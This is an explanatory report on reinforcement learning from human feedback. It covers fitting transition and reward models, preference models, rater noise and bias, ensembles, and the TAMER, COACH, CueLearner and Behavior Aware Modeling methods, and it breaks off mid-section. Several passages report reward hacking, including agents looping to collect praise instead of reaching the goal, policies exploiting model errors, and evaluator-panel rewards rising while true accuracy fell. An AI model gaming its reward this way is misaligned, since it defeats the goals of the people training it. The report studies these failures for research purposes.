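# Fitting and correcting a learned environment model with human feedback, and the risks of trusting the result

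## Learned environment models and what human feedback can tell them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment and does much of its practising there, where mistakes have no real-world consequences. The environment model has two parts: a transition model, which estimates what will follow an action, and a reward model, which estimates how good a state, an action or an outcome is. Sensors and logs usually supply the data for the transition model. For the reward model, developers ask people, because there is often no instrument that can measure qualities such as how tidy a room is or how considerate a driver is. People can also often see when a simulation is wrong. A method proposed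 in 2026 would use such judgements to correct the transition model as well, though its first tests used a program in place of human judges.

### A robot in a grid

Suppose a robot drives on a floor of 25 squares. The goal is three squares to the right of the start. A wall one square thick and three squares long blocks the direct line, and the way around it takes seven moves. The *state* is the square the robot is on, and its *actions* are the four directions it can drive. A *transition* is one step, consisting of a state, an action, and the state that follows. The wheels sometimes slip, so "drive right" moves the robot one square nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it in place. Driving at the wall always leaves it in place. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, here 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other move. The *policy* is the robot's rule for picking an action in each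 state.

The robot tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and no slips, the seven-move route earns 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If there were a three-move route through the wall, it would earn 0.9², or 0.81.

### Fitting the transition model

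The robot does not know these probabilities and has to estimate them from the transitions it has recorded. When the states are few, counting is enough. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule: divide the number of times that action *a* in state *s* led to state *s′* by the number of times the agent tried *a* in *s*. Ten tries and nine moves give 0.9. This is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the value that makes the recorded data most probable. If *p* is the chance of moving, the robot's record has probability p⁹(1 − p), which comes to 0.039 at p = 0.9 and only 0.012 at p = 0.7. Camera images and joint angles have far too many states to count, so there a neural network takes the place of the table, and training adjusts its parameters θ to maximise the same quantity in logarithms, summed over all recorded transitions:

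Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a; θ)

For an action that the robot has never tried, counting gives zero divided by zero, so someone has to choose a default. The rule that Luo and colleagues print assigns an equal chance to every square (4% each on this floor) and the lowest possible reward. R-MAX, an exploration algorithm from 2002 that they also describe, assigns the highest possible reward so that the agent will try the action. Both defaults are sensible, but neither contains any evidence about the square. A neural network extrapolates instead, without showing where data is missing. If the robot has only ever driven right across open floor, its network may well predict one square of progress everywhere, even at the wall.

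The agent then uses the fitted model in place of the environment. In the simplest scheme, *certainty equivalence*, the agent treats its current estimates of transitions and rewards as if they were the real ones (*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, 2011). The agent can use these estimates to plan. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), the agent simulates many sequences of actions at every step and carries out the first action of the best one. Alternatively, a policy can train on *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of states and actions that the transition model produces. Using a model can greatly reduce the amount of data needed from the environment. On a simulated running robot, Chua and colleagues needed 8 times less data than one leading method without a model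 and 125 times less than another.

The drawback is that each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so errors build up. The simulation lemma, which Luo and colleagues restate, bounds the resulting error. Suppose that the transition model misplaces at most one percentage point of probability for any state and action, and that the largest reward is 1. At γ = 0.9, the model's estimate of a policy's return can be wrong by up to 0.9, out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, it can be wrong by up to 99, out of 100. Real models usually do better than this worst case, but it explains why some researchers keep imagined rollouts under about ten steps. The error caused by the reward model grows only in proportion to the horizon, and Luo and colleagues consider it the milder problem. That comparison assumes a known limit on the error in every state, which nobody can guarantee for a reward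 model trained on a few thousand human clicks.

Training also steers a policy towards behaviour whose value the model overestimates. For the robot, going through a gap in the wall that exists only in the model has a value of 0.81, compared with 0.53 for the real way round. Researchers call this *model exploitation* when the error is in the transition model, and *reward hacking* when it is in the reward model.

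### What a rater can supply

A *rater* is anyone whose judgements serve as training data. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts their feedback along nine dimensions. Five forms of feedback matter here.

| Form | What the rater does | With the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval signal, or evaluative feedback | Signals "good" or "bad" about what the agent just did | Presses "good" as it turns towards the goal |
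| Class label | Puts a state or a clip into one of a few named classes | Marks a square "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Reward curve | Draws a line along the length of a clip, higher where things go better | Lets the line climb as the robot nears the goal |
| Correction | Shows or states what the agent should have done | Replaces "right" with "up" in front of the wall |
| Preference | Picks the better, or the more realistic, of two clips | Picks the seven-move run over a nine-move run |

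Approval signals, class labels and reward curves are absolute judgements, in that each concerns one piece of behaviour at a time. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, people watched single short clips and gave each one a label such as "good" or "bad". Raters must apply the same standard across hundreds of clips. Stating a preference between two clips is less demanding. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each.

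A preference is only a choice, however, and the agent needs a number. Christiano and colleagues got from one to the other with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward that the reward model assigns to clip A. The model then gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

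Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players predicting how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ is 1 if the rater picks A, 0 if the rater picks B, and ½ for a tie. With a reward difference of 1, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the loss on that pair is lowest when the reward difference is almost exactly 1.

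The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every step would not change any prediction for clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the fitted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because the formula approaches certainty as the difference grows, while people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. This assumption turns 0.73 into 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95.

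The rest of this report depends on distinguishing human judgements from the model fitted to them. If eight in ten raters preferred A to B, that is an observation, from which a fitted model might estimate that A is worth 1.4 more than B. The estimate holds only if the model's formula describes the raters and the raters judged the right thing. The policy trains on this estimate, not on the judgements themselves. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) similarly treats hand-written reward functions as observations that may imperfectly reflect what a designer wants.

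A judgement can also be evidence about different things, depending on the question. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, point out that a rater may prefer a clip in which an agent slips through a wall when asked in which clip the agent does the task better, but reject it when asked which clip is more realistic. The first answer is evidence about the goal, and the second is evidence about the environment.

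### Noise, gaps and shared error

An estimate can be wrong because of random noise in the judgements, because the data do not cover the states that matter, or because the raters all err in the same direction. Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces only the error from noise.

Noise comes from slips of the hand, tiredness and close calls, and it varies from one judgement to the next. If the true rate of preference for A is 0.73, an estimate from a hundred independent judgements has a typical error of about 4 percentage points, and ten thousand judgements reduce that to 0.4. Reward models tolerate a good deal of noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a language-model reward model after making part of its training labels random. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, and 0.532 with all of them,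 where guessing scores 0.5. Noise still does some harm when labels are scarce. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people mislabelled 5 to 10% of the comparisons. In tests with simulated raters, such error rates mattered little in most games but did serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

*Coverage* is how far the data reach the states and actions that the trained policy will visit. In a second version of the simulation lemma, the error in a policy's estimated return depends both on how well the model fits the recorded data and on how far the policy departs from the one that collected them. After a million records of the robot crossing open floor, another one adds no information about the wall, but a single record of it driving into the wall would. Reward models have the same weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists among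 the practical problems of preference data that a policy after training may produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Filling a gap in coverage requires labels in that gap, and the total number of labels matters little.

Shared error is harder to spot. Suppose the raters watch the robot through a camera whose angle makes the square beside the goal look like the goal. They will all approve when it parks there, and each new rater will make the wrong estimate more precise. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) builds this distinction into its model of a rater, with one parameter for how random the choices are and another for how well the rater knows the true reward. A careful rater with poor knowledge gives answers that consistently reflect the wrong reward. Most people may also share certain errors. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback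 for text generation, mentions that people who train learning agents give much more praise than criticism, which can lead an agent to avoid the goal it should reach.

An error that raters share does more harm when it favours some behaviours over others than when it shifts every rating equally. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting the ratings systematically made hardly any difference, presumably because a rater who marks everything one point too high does not change the order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a hypothetical case in which stress changes raters' preferences. A fifth of the labels come from affected raters, who choose one kind of answer 15 percentage points more often. If that answer should be chosen 50% of the time, it is instead chosen 53% of the time, and the fitted reward difference moves from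 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels does not remove this error. If raters also work in groups of 200 under common conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a thousand of them provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The paper offers these figures as illustrations of a hypothesis and proposes a way to test it, but nobody has yet measured the effect in real preference data.

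### Ensembles

It would help an agent to know where its model lacks data. Chua and colleagues separate the randomness of the world, such as the slipping wheels, from *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data. A single network can learn to predict the slips, but its output does not show whether its training data covered the case at hand. The usual remedy is to train an *ensemble* of networks. Chua and colleagues train five, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. The idea, as described in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the networks converge on the same prediction where there are data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The robot's five networks would all predict a 0.9 chance of moving on open floor, but at the untested wall their predictions would, with luck, differ.

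Ensembles can also be used with reward models. Christiano and colleagues averaged the outputs of several reward models and asked raters to compare the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most. They called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and it made the results worse in some tasks.

Disagreement is a less reliable sign of error far from the training data, where a warning would be most useful. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and actual error in situations like those the task policy meets, but only 0.027 under random behaviour. The size of the disagreement is also an unreliable estimate of the size of the error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a published robotic model whose ensemble members shared part of their network. Training the members separately roughly halved the overconfidence,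 but a hundred steps ahead the stated uncertainty was still 5.2 times too small, and ranges that should have held the true outcome 68% of the time held it 15% of the time. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. Away from the data, the spread of an ensemble can reflect the scale of the networks' random starting weights, which is a training setting.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with long rollouts in models that compress camera images into an internal state. The imagined rollouts can drift back towards familiar states when the real system would not. The ensemble members then agree again even as the prediction moves away from reality, and where the familiar states are also rewarded, the model overestimates the return. Disagreement is therefore better used as a rough guide to where data are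 missing than as a probability of error.

For shared error it is no guide at all. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

variance of the average judge's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If five judges with σ² = 1 make independent errors, their average has an error variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92, barely below that of a single judge, and the disagreement falls to 0.08. The judges therefore agree more as their average becomes less reliable. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the part of the error that all the judges share. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount,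 the scores would not change.

Experiments with language models agree with this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the last stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), rewards from a panel of evaluator models kept rising late in training while the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Finding this kind of error requires a measurement from outside the panel, just as someone has to check the robot's position directly to find that it parked one square short.

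## TAMER: approval signals given while the agent acts

A rater can give an approval signal with one key press while the agent keeps acting. TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", uses these signals to fit a model that predicts them. The agent acts on the predictions, so it can continue after the rater stops giving signals. Some earlier systems instead used people's signals directly as reward in a standard learning algorithm. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed the method and tried it on Tetris. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added a way to handle tasks that run too fast for a rater to judge each action separately.

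### Predicting the rater

The model, written Ĥ(s, a), estimates the numerical signal that the rater would give for action *a* in state *s*. At each step, if a signal has arrived, the agent adjusts the model to shrink the difference between that signal and its prediction. If none has arrived, it leaves the model unchanged, since the rater may have looked away. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. The predictions do not have to be accurate in size, as long as they rank the actions in the order the rater would.

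Ĥ is a reward model, but the agent does not add up its outputs over future steps as it would with ordinary reward. Knox and Stone argue that the rater has already considered where the action leads. When the robot turns to go around the wall, for example, the rater presses "good" because that way leads to the goal. The signal therefore covers the action's long-term consequences, and the agent needs neither a transition model nor a plan. In the notation of returns, the agent sets the discount factor γ to 0.

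A drawback of this simplicity is that Ĥ contains what the rater wants done in each state but not the goal behind it. If someone blocks the robot's usual way around the wall, the robot will keep driving at the obstacle until the rater teaches it otherwise, whereas an agent that knew the goal and had a transition model could work out another route. The agent also depends on the rater to make it try new actions. Punishing an action lowers Ĥ's prediction for it until another action ranks higher, which works only if the rater can recognise a bad choice.

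### Sharing out a late signal

In Tetris the agent places less than one piece a second, so a rater can judge each placement. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gather speed for the climb, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. People need at least 200 milliseconds to react, so the agent has acted again before a rater can respond.

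TAMER assumes that each signal is about one recent step and that the delay between the step and the signal follows a known probability distribution. A step's *credit* is the probability that the signal is about that step, which equals the share of the delay distribution that falls within the step. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 200 and 600 milliseconds was equally likely.

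Suppose a rater presses "good", worth 1, just as a step ends. The table shows invented predictions for each of the last four steps.

| Time before the press | Part within 200–600 ms | Credit | Prediction before | Prediction after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–150 ms | 0 ms | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 150–300 ms | 100 ms | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 300–450 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 450–600 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

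The agent first weights its predictions by credit and adds them: 0.25 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.45. The error is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If each step has its own entry in the model and the learning rate is 0.2, each prediction rises by 0.2 × 0.55 × credit, or about 0.03 for the second row and 0.04 for the third and fourth.

If the rater meant to praise only one of these steps, the other two also received some praise by mistake. These errors should average out over many presses, unless the same actions always occur together.

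### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, using one key for praise and another for punishment. At least a quarter of each group could not program. Knox and Stone told the trainers what counted as a good score but nothing about how the agent learned.

The Tetris results come from each person's third training run, after two for practice. By its third game, the average agent cleared 65.89 lines. The best earlier method of a similar kind cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly among policies eventually did far better, with one clearing 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, but they had learned nothing in the first hundred. Most raters stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not get the agent to play any better. Human teaching made early learning very fast, but the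 raters' own understanding of the game then seems to have limited how well the agents could play.

In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the true reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one Sarsa agent to do well over 3 episodes and another over 20. The TAMER agents beat the first throughout. They beat the second for about five episodes and then matched it. Agents trained by the five worst raters ended up performing somewhat worse than the better-tuned Sarsa agent. The four raters without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

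### Praise that depends on the agent's record

TAMER treats the rater's signal as depending only on the state and the action. Knox and Stone suspected that this was not quite right, because raters would expect more of an agent as it improved, so they chose a learning method that could adapt as the signals changed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this suspicion in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

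They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for treats at one end and a mild electric shock at the other. The dog ignored this feedback and followed a script. In the first two runs, one group saw it walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the shortest safe route. In the third and last run, all three groups saw the roundabout route.

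Everyone saw the same first step in the last run. Its median score was 24 among people who had seen the dog do worse before, −23.5 among those who had seen no change, and −18 among those who had seen it do better. A model that pools these scores would treat the differences as noise around a value near zero, even though the participants were responding sensibly to what they had seen.

The experiment shows that the agent's record matters, but it provides little evidence for a theory of how. The participants knew beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have strengthened the effect, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. The average score in the improving group was 9.8, barely distinguishable from zero.

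### Reading the signal as an advantage

The remedy that MacGlashan and colleagues propose is to interpret the signal as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent normally does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows its current policy from state *s* onward.

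Suppose the robot at the wall already knows the best route from every other square. A seven-move trip is worth 0.53 and a nine-move trip 0.43. While the robot still drives into the wall nearly every time, V is about 0, so a first move that leads to the nine-move trip has an advantage of 0.43 and the rater praises it. Once the robot nearly always takes the seven-move route, V is 0.53, so the same move has an advantage of −0.10 and the rater criticizes it. The advantage of the best first move has also fallen, from 0.53 to 0, so praise for it fades even though the rater hasn't changed their mind.

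The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. Each signal *f* changes the parameters θ of the policy π directly, with a learning rate α:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Praise therefore always makes an action more likely, a rebuke makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum if the signals equal the advantage on average.

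Real raters can only guess at the advantage by watching the agent. In the dog experiment, people who saw no change should have given scores near zero, but they gave clearly negative ones. The proof still holds for such strict raters if they subtract the same amount from the score of every action in a given state, as with the evenly shifted ratings described earlier.

To compare the algorithms under controlled conditions, MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the rater with a program that gave three kinds of feedback in a small grid. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. The third algorithm, Q-learning, is a standard method that treats feedback as reward and adds it up over time.

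| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward: 5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Does poorly unless feedback also reaches earlier actions |
| Verdict on each action: 1 for every correct move as well | Does poorly | Learns slightly better than COACH | Learns well |
| Advantage over the current policy | Fails in 14% of runs even after 100 episodes | Fails throughout in 29% of runs | Learns best |

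Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it assumes, so the choice between TAMER and COACH depends on how people give feedback.

A test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, exposed a weakness in TAMER. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still near a ball, using a rapid burst of praise that added up to a large number, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer praised it once for this, and it drove off. Suppose the model predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving. If an update covers 60% of the gap between prediction and signal, a single signal of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.6, below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, the same praise would have made staying more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours in the study, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned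 three. However, the only trainer was one of the paper's authors and used teaching techniques that COACH was built to exploit.

COACH uses each signal once to change the policy and keeps no separate estimate of what the rater wanted, so it has no equivalent of TAMER's fitted Ĥ to inspect or use as the reward for another agent.

### Loops that collect praise

Using human signals as ordinary reward can cause a different failure, in which the robot avoids finishing its task so that it can keep collecting praise. Suppose the robot is one square from the goal. Entering the goal earns praise of 1 and ends the run. Backing away earns a mild rebuke of −0.5, and moving forward again earns 1. With a discount factor γ of 0, the robot compares 1 with −0.5 and finishes. At γ = 0.9, backing away and returning forever is worth (−0.5 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.1, compared with 1 for finishing, so the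 robot never enters the goal. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth nearly 25.

The loop yields net positive reward because raters tend to give more praise than blame. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone added up the signals of 46 people who trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

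They then took the 19 reward models from the Mountain Car experiment and trained new agents to maximise the predicted praise at different discount factors. All 19 agents ended with the worst possible score on the task at γ = 1, as did 18 at γ = 0.99. The agents typically drove well at first and then quickly got worse, and all five that Knox and Stone watched at γ = 1 were going in loops. This was reward hacking, since all 19 models predicted more praise per episode for the agent trained at γ = 1 than for the one trained at γ = 0.

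Those raters had taught an agent that looked only at the next signal, so they might have taught a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone checked this with 42 people, who each trained an agent in a maze at one of five discount factors. The agent had the true transition model, so any failure had to come from the signals or the way it used them. Success still fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Some people tried to adapt. One, at γ = 0.9, found that praise had little effect and reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Even so, 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained at least one loop with more praise than blame.

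Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, partly solved this problem by letting the agent's task continue after it reached the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. In simple tasks, this reduced the problem, sometimes eliminating it, and let agents learn successfully while valuing future signals. The problem returned when agents updated their estimates more often for nearby states than for distant ones, a shortcut that larger tasks are likely to require.

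### Later work

TAMER and COACH are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers have continued to question the methods' assumptions about raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) modelled raters who are unsure of the best action and may praise anything close to it. In their model, the chance of praise falls gradually with distance from the rater's preferred action, and they report better results than existing methods in simulations and with human participants. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour even when the feedback is the advantage, the case it was designed for. They proposed a variant, E-COACH,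 and proved that it converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds.

Other work asks the rater for more than approval. In Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, the rater says how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". A neural network φ learns to predict these corrections, and the agent applies it repeatedly to its own proposed action:

new action = old action + φ(state, old action)

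The process stops when the action hardly changes or after a set number of rounds. As in TAMER, the model can replace the rater, but here following the model's output leads to actions unlike those in its training data. The labels cover actions that the original policy chose, and the predictions become less reliable as each round moves the action further from them. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect new labels on the refined actions and retrain the model. Where they expect the right action to be close to the original, they also limit how far refinement can move it.

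In simulation, programs rather than people supplied the labels. In a billiards game, using 500 to 1,000 corrections to guide exploration cut the number of training steps by about a third. Getting the same gain from approval signals took five times as many labels. A four-legged robot that had to find its way to a goal needed 350 to 500 corrections, almost ten times as many approval signals, or just 50 to 100 full demonstrations. For a test on a physical robot, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes. The robot then crossed several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

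The same method could adapt a finished policy if the change was small. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. They then moved the robot to a building with doorways and narrow corridors unlike anything in its training, where it succeeded 68% of the time. Refinement that could change the robot's direction by at most 60 degrees left success at 65%. With no effective limit, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program with the same freedom reached 93%, so better corrections were possible than those the learned model produced.

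## Behavior Aware Modeling: learning how the world works from a teacher

TAMER and COACH learn what to do from a rater's signals, and neither has a transition model. But people who train an agent often know a good deal about its environment. A nurse who shows a delivery robot the way to the pharmacy chooses her route using what she knows about the hospital's layout and whether someone pushing a trolley will make way. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2019) proposed Behavior Aware Modeling (BAM), an algorithm that recovers some of this knowledge. BAM fits the transition model to a teacher's demonstrations and approval signals, together with the goals of the tasks she is teaching.

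BAM generalises *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which estimates the reward function behind a person's demonstrations. An IRL algorithm needs a transition model to interpret the demonstrations, because a detour around a square shows a dislike of that square only if crossing it was possible. Designers usually supply this model, or the agent fits it to recorded transitions. BAM also uses the detour as evidence about whether crossing was possible.

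### How the teacher chooses

BAM assumes that the teacher ranks actions by a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), her own estimate of the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts reasonably well. Her estimate depends on what she wants, which BAM represents as a cost C(s) (a negative reward), and on T(s, a, s′), the probability she assigns to s′ being the next state.

An algorithm called *soft value iteration* computes the Q-function from these two ingredients. It repeats two steps a fixed number of times, looking one move further ahead each time:

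Q(s, a) = −C(s) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), where π(a | s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a))

The second line gives the value of a state as an average over actions, weighted by how likely the teacher is to choose each one. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. If two actions are worth 0.53 and 0.43 and β is 10, she picks the better one 73% of the time, and the state is worth 0.50. Ordinary value iteration would give 0.53, as if she always picked the better one.

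Averaging allows for a teacher who makes mistakes. It also makes Q change smoothly with every transition probability, including those for moves that a perfect planner would never make. An algorithm can therefore calculate how a small change to any part of the transition model affects the probability of the teacher's actions.

### One objective for two kinds of data

BAM looks for the transition parameters θ and the cost parameters φ₁, φ₂, … (one set for each task) that maximise

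Σ log P(teacher's actions and signals in task i | Q computed from θ and φᵢ) + Σ log T(s, a, s′; θ)

plus regularisation terms that discourage extreme parameter values. The second sum is the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to recorded transitions. The first sum adds the teacher's data. Since θ appears in both, a transition model has to account for what happened when the agent moved and for why the teacher chose as she did.

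Loftin and colleagues alternate between improving the costs with the transition model fixed and improving the transition model with the costs fixed. They found this more efficient and reliable in practice than adjusting both at once, though they give no proof that it finds the best solution.

### Walls the agent never touched

The robot in the grid shows how a detour can reveal a wall. Suppose the wall stands directly to the right of the start, nobody has recorded the robot driving into it, and the teacher demonstrates the seven-move route, which begins with two moves up. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore slips, compare only "up" with "right", and use the value of the best route after each move, with γ = 0.9 and β = 10.

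| Transition model | Value of "right" | Value of "up" | Probability of first "up" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Wall | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

On open floor, going up first would waste two moves, so a sensible teacher would seldom do it. The first move up is 3.6 times as probable with a wall as without one. The second multiplies that ratio by 3.2, so after two moves the demonstration favours the wall by about 11 to 1, although the robot has never touched it.

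In Loftin and colleagues' Doorway environment, the agent starts in the bottom three rows of a grid and can reach its four possible goals only through a gap in a wall. An optimal demonstration never touches the wall, so the recorded transitions contain no sign of it. BAM inferred the doorway's location from the teacher's routes and used it in all four tasks. IRL with a transition model fitted only to recorded transitions had to represent the wall as penalties and learn them separately for each task.

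The same reasoning can reveal what a tool does. In a farming environment, an agent carrying one implement had to work on a field that required a plow. The teacher first drove away from the field to fetch the plow. BAM could infer that the other implements would not have worked, because otherwise the trip would have been pointless.

### The meaning of silence

Approval signals enter the objective through a model of when the teacher gives them. BAM first computes the action's advantage δ, here defined as its Q-value minus the plain average of the Q-values of all actions in that state. The chances of praise and criticism are then

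P(praise) = (1 − μ⁺) [(1 − 2ε) σ(αδ) + ε]

P(criticism) = (1 − μ⁻) [(1 − 2ε) σ(−αδ) + ε]

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The scale α sets how sharply the teacher distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and ε is her error rate. The *silence rates* μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the chances that she says nothing after judging an action good or bad. Whatever probability remains belongs to silence.

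A teacher with α = 1, ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.5 and μ⁻ = 0.1 lets half of the good actions pass without comment but criticises nine in ten of the bad ones.

| | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher judges the action good | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Praise | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Criticism | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Silence | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Silence is more probable after the better action, so it counts as mild approval. If the agent considered the two cases equally likely beforehand, silence raises the probability of the good case to 64%, and praise raises it to 71%. Swapping the two silence rates would make silence mild disapproval, and equal rates would make it uninformative.

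Teachers like the one in this example seem to be rare. The feedback model comes from *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), in which people trained a virtual dog to chase rats off a screen. Of 227 training sessions with volunteers, 125 were mostly praise for right actions and silence for wrong ones, 93 had frequent praise and criticism, and only 6 had criticism for wrong actions and silence for right ones. Many of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is common advice. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk mostly used both praise and criticism, but those who favoured one still nearly always favoured praise. An agent that treats silence as approval will therefore misinterpret many more trainers than it interprets correctly.

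The 2015 work addresses this by inferring the silence rates during training. Once explicit signals have established the right action in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions there. In one of the volunteer studies, agents that did this learned the complete behaviour in significantly fewer steps than agents that assumed equal rates. In BAM, the designer sets the rates instead. A poor choice could do more damage in BAM than in a method that learns only a policy, because the misread silences also influence the transition model.

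The definition of advantage is another weak point. BAM compares each action with a random choice, so it predicts that a teacher will respond to a decent move in the same way however skilled the agent has become. MacGlashan and colleagues found with their virtual dog that people's responses changed with the agent's skill.

### Results with simulated teachers

Loftin and colleagues compared BAM with two alternatives. What they call model-based IRL uses the IRL method with a transition model fitted only to recorded transitions. *Behavioural cloning* copies the teacher's action in each state and does not generalise to other states. The tests covered grids with obstacles, the farming tasks, and a "gravity" game in which coloured squares changed which direction the agent could not move in. A program played the teacher and demonstrated the best policy for every task in each round.

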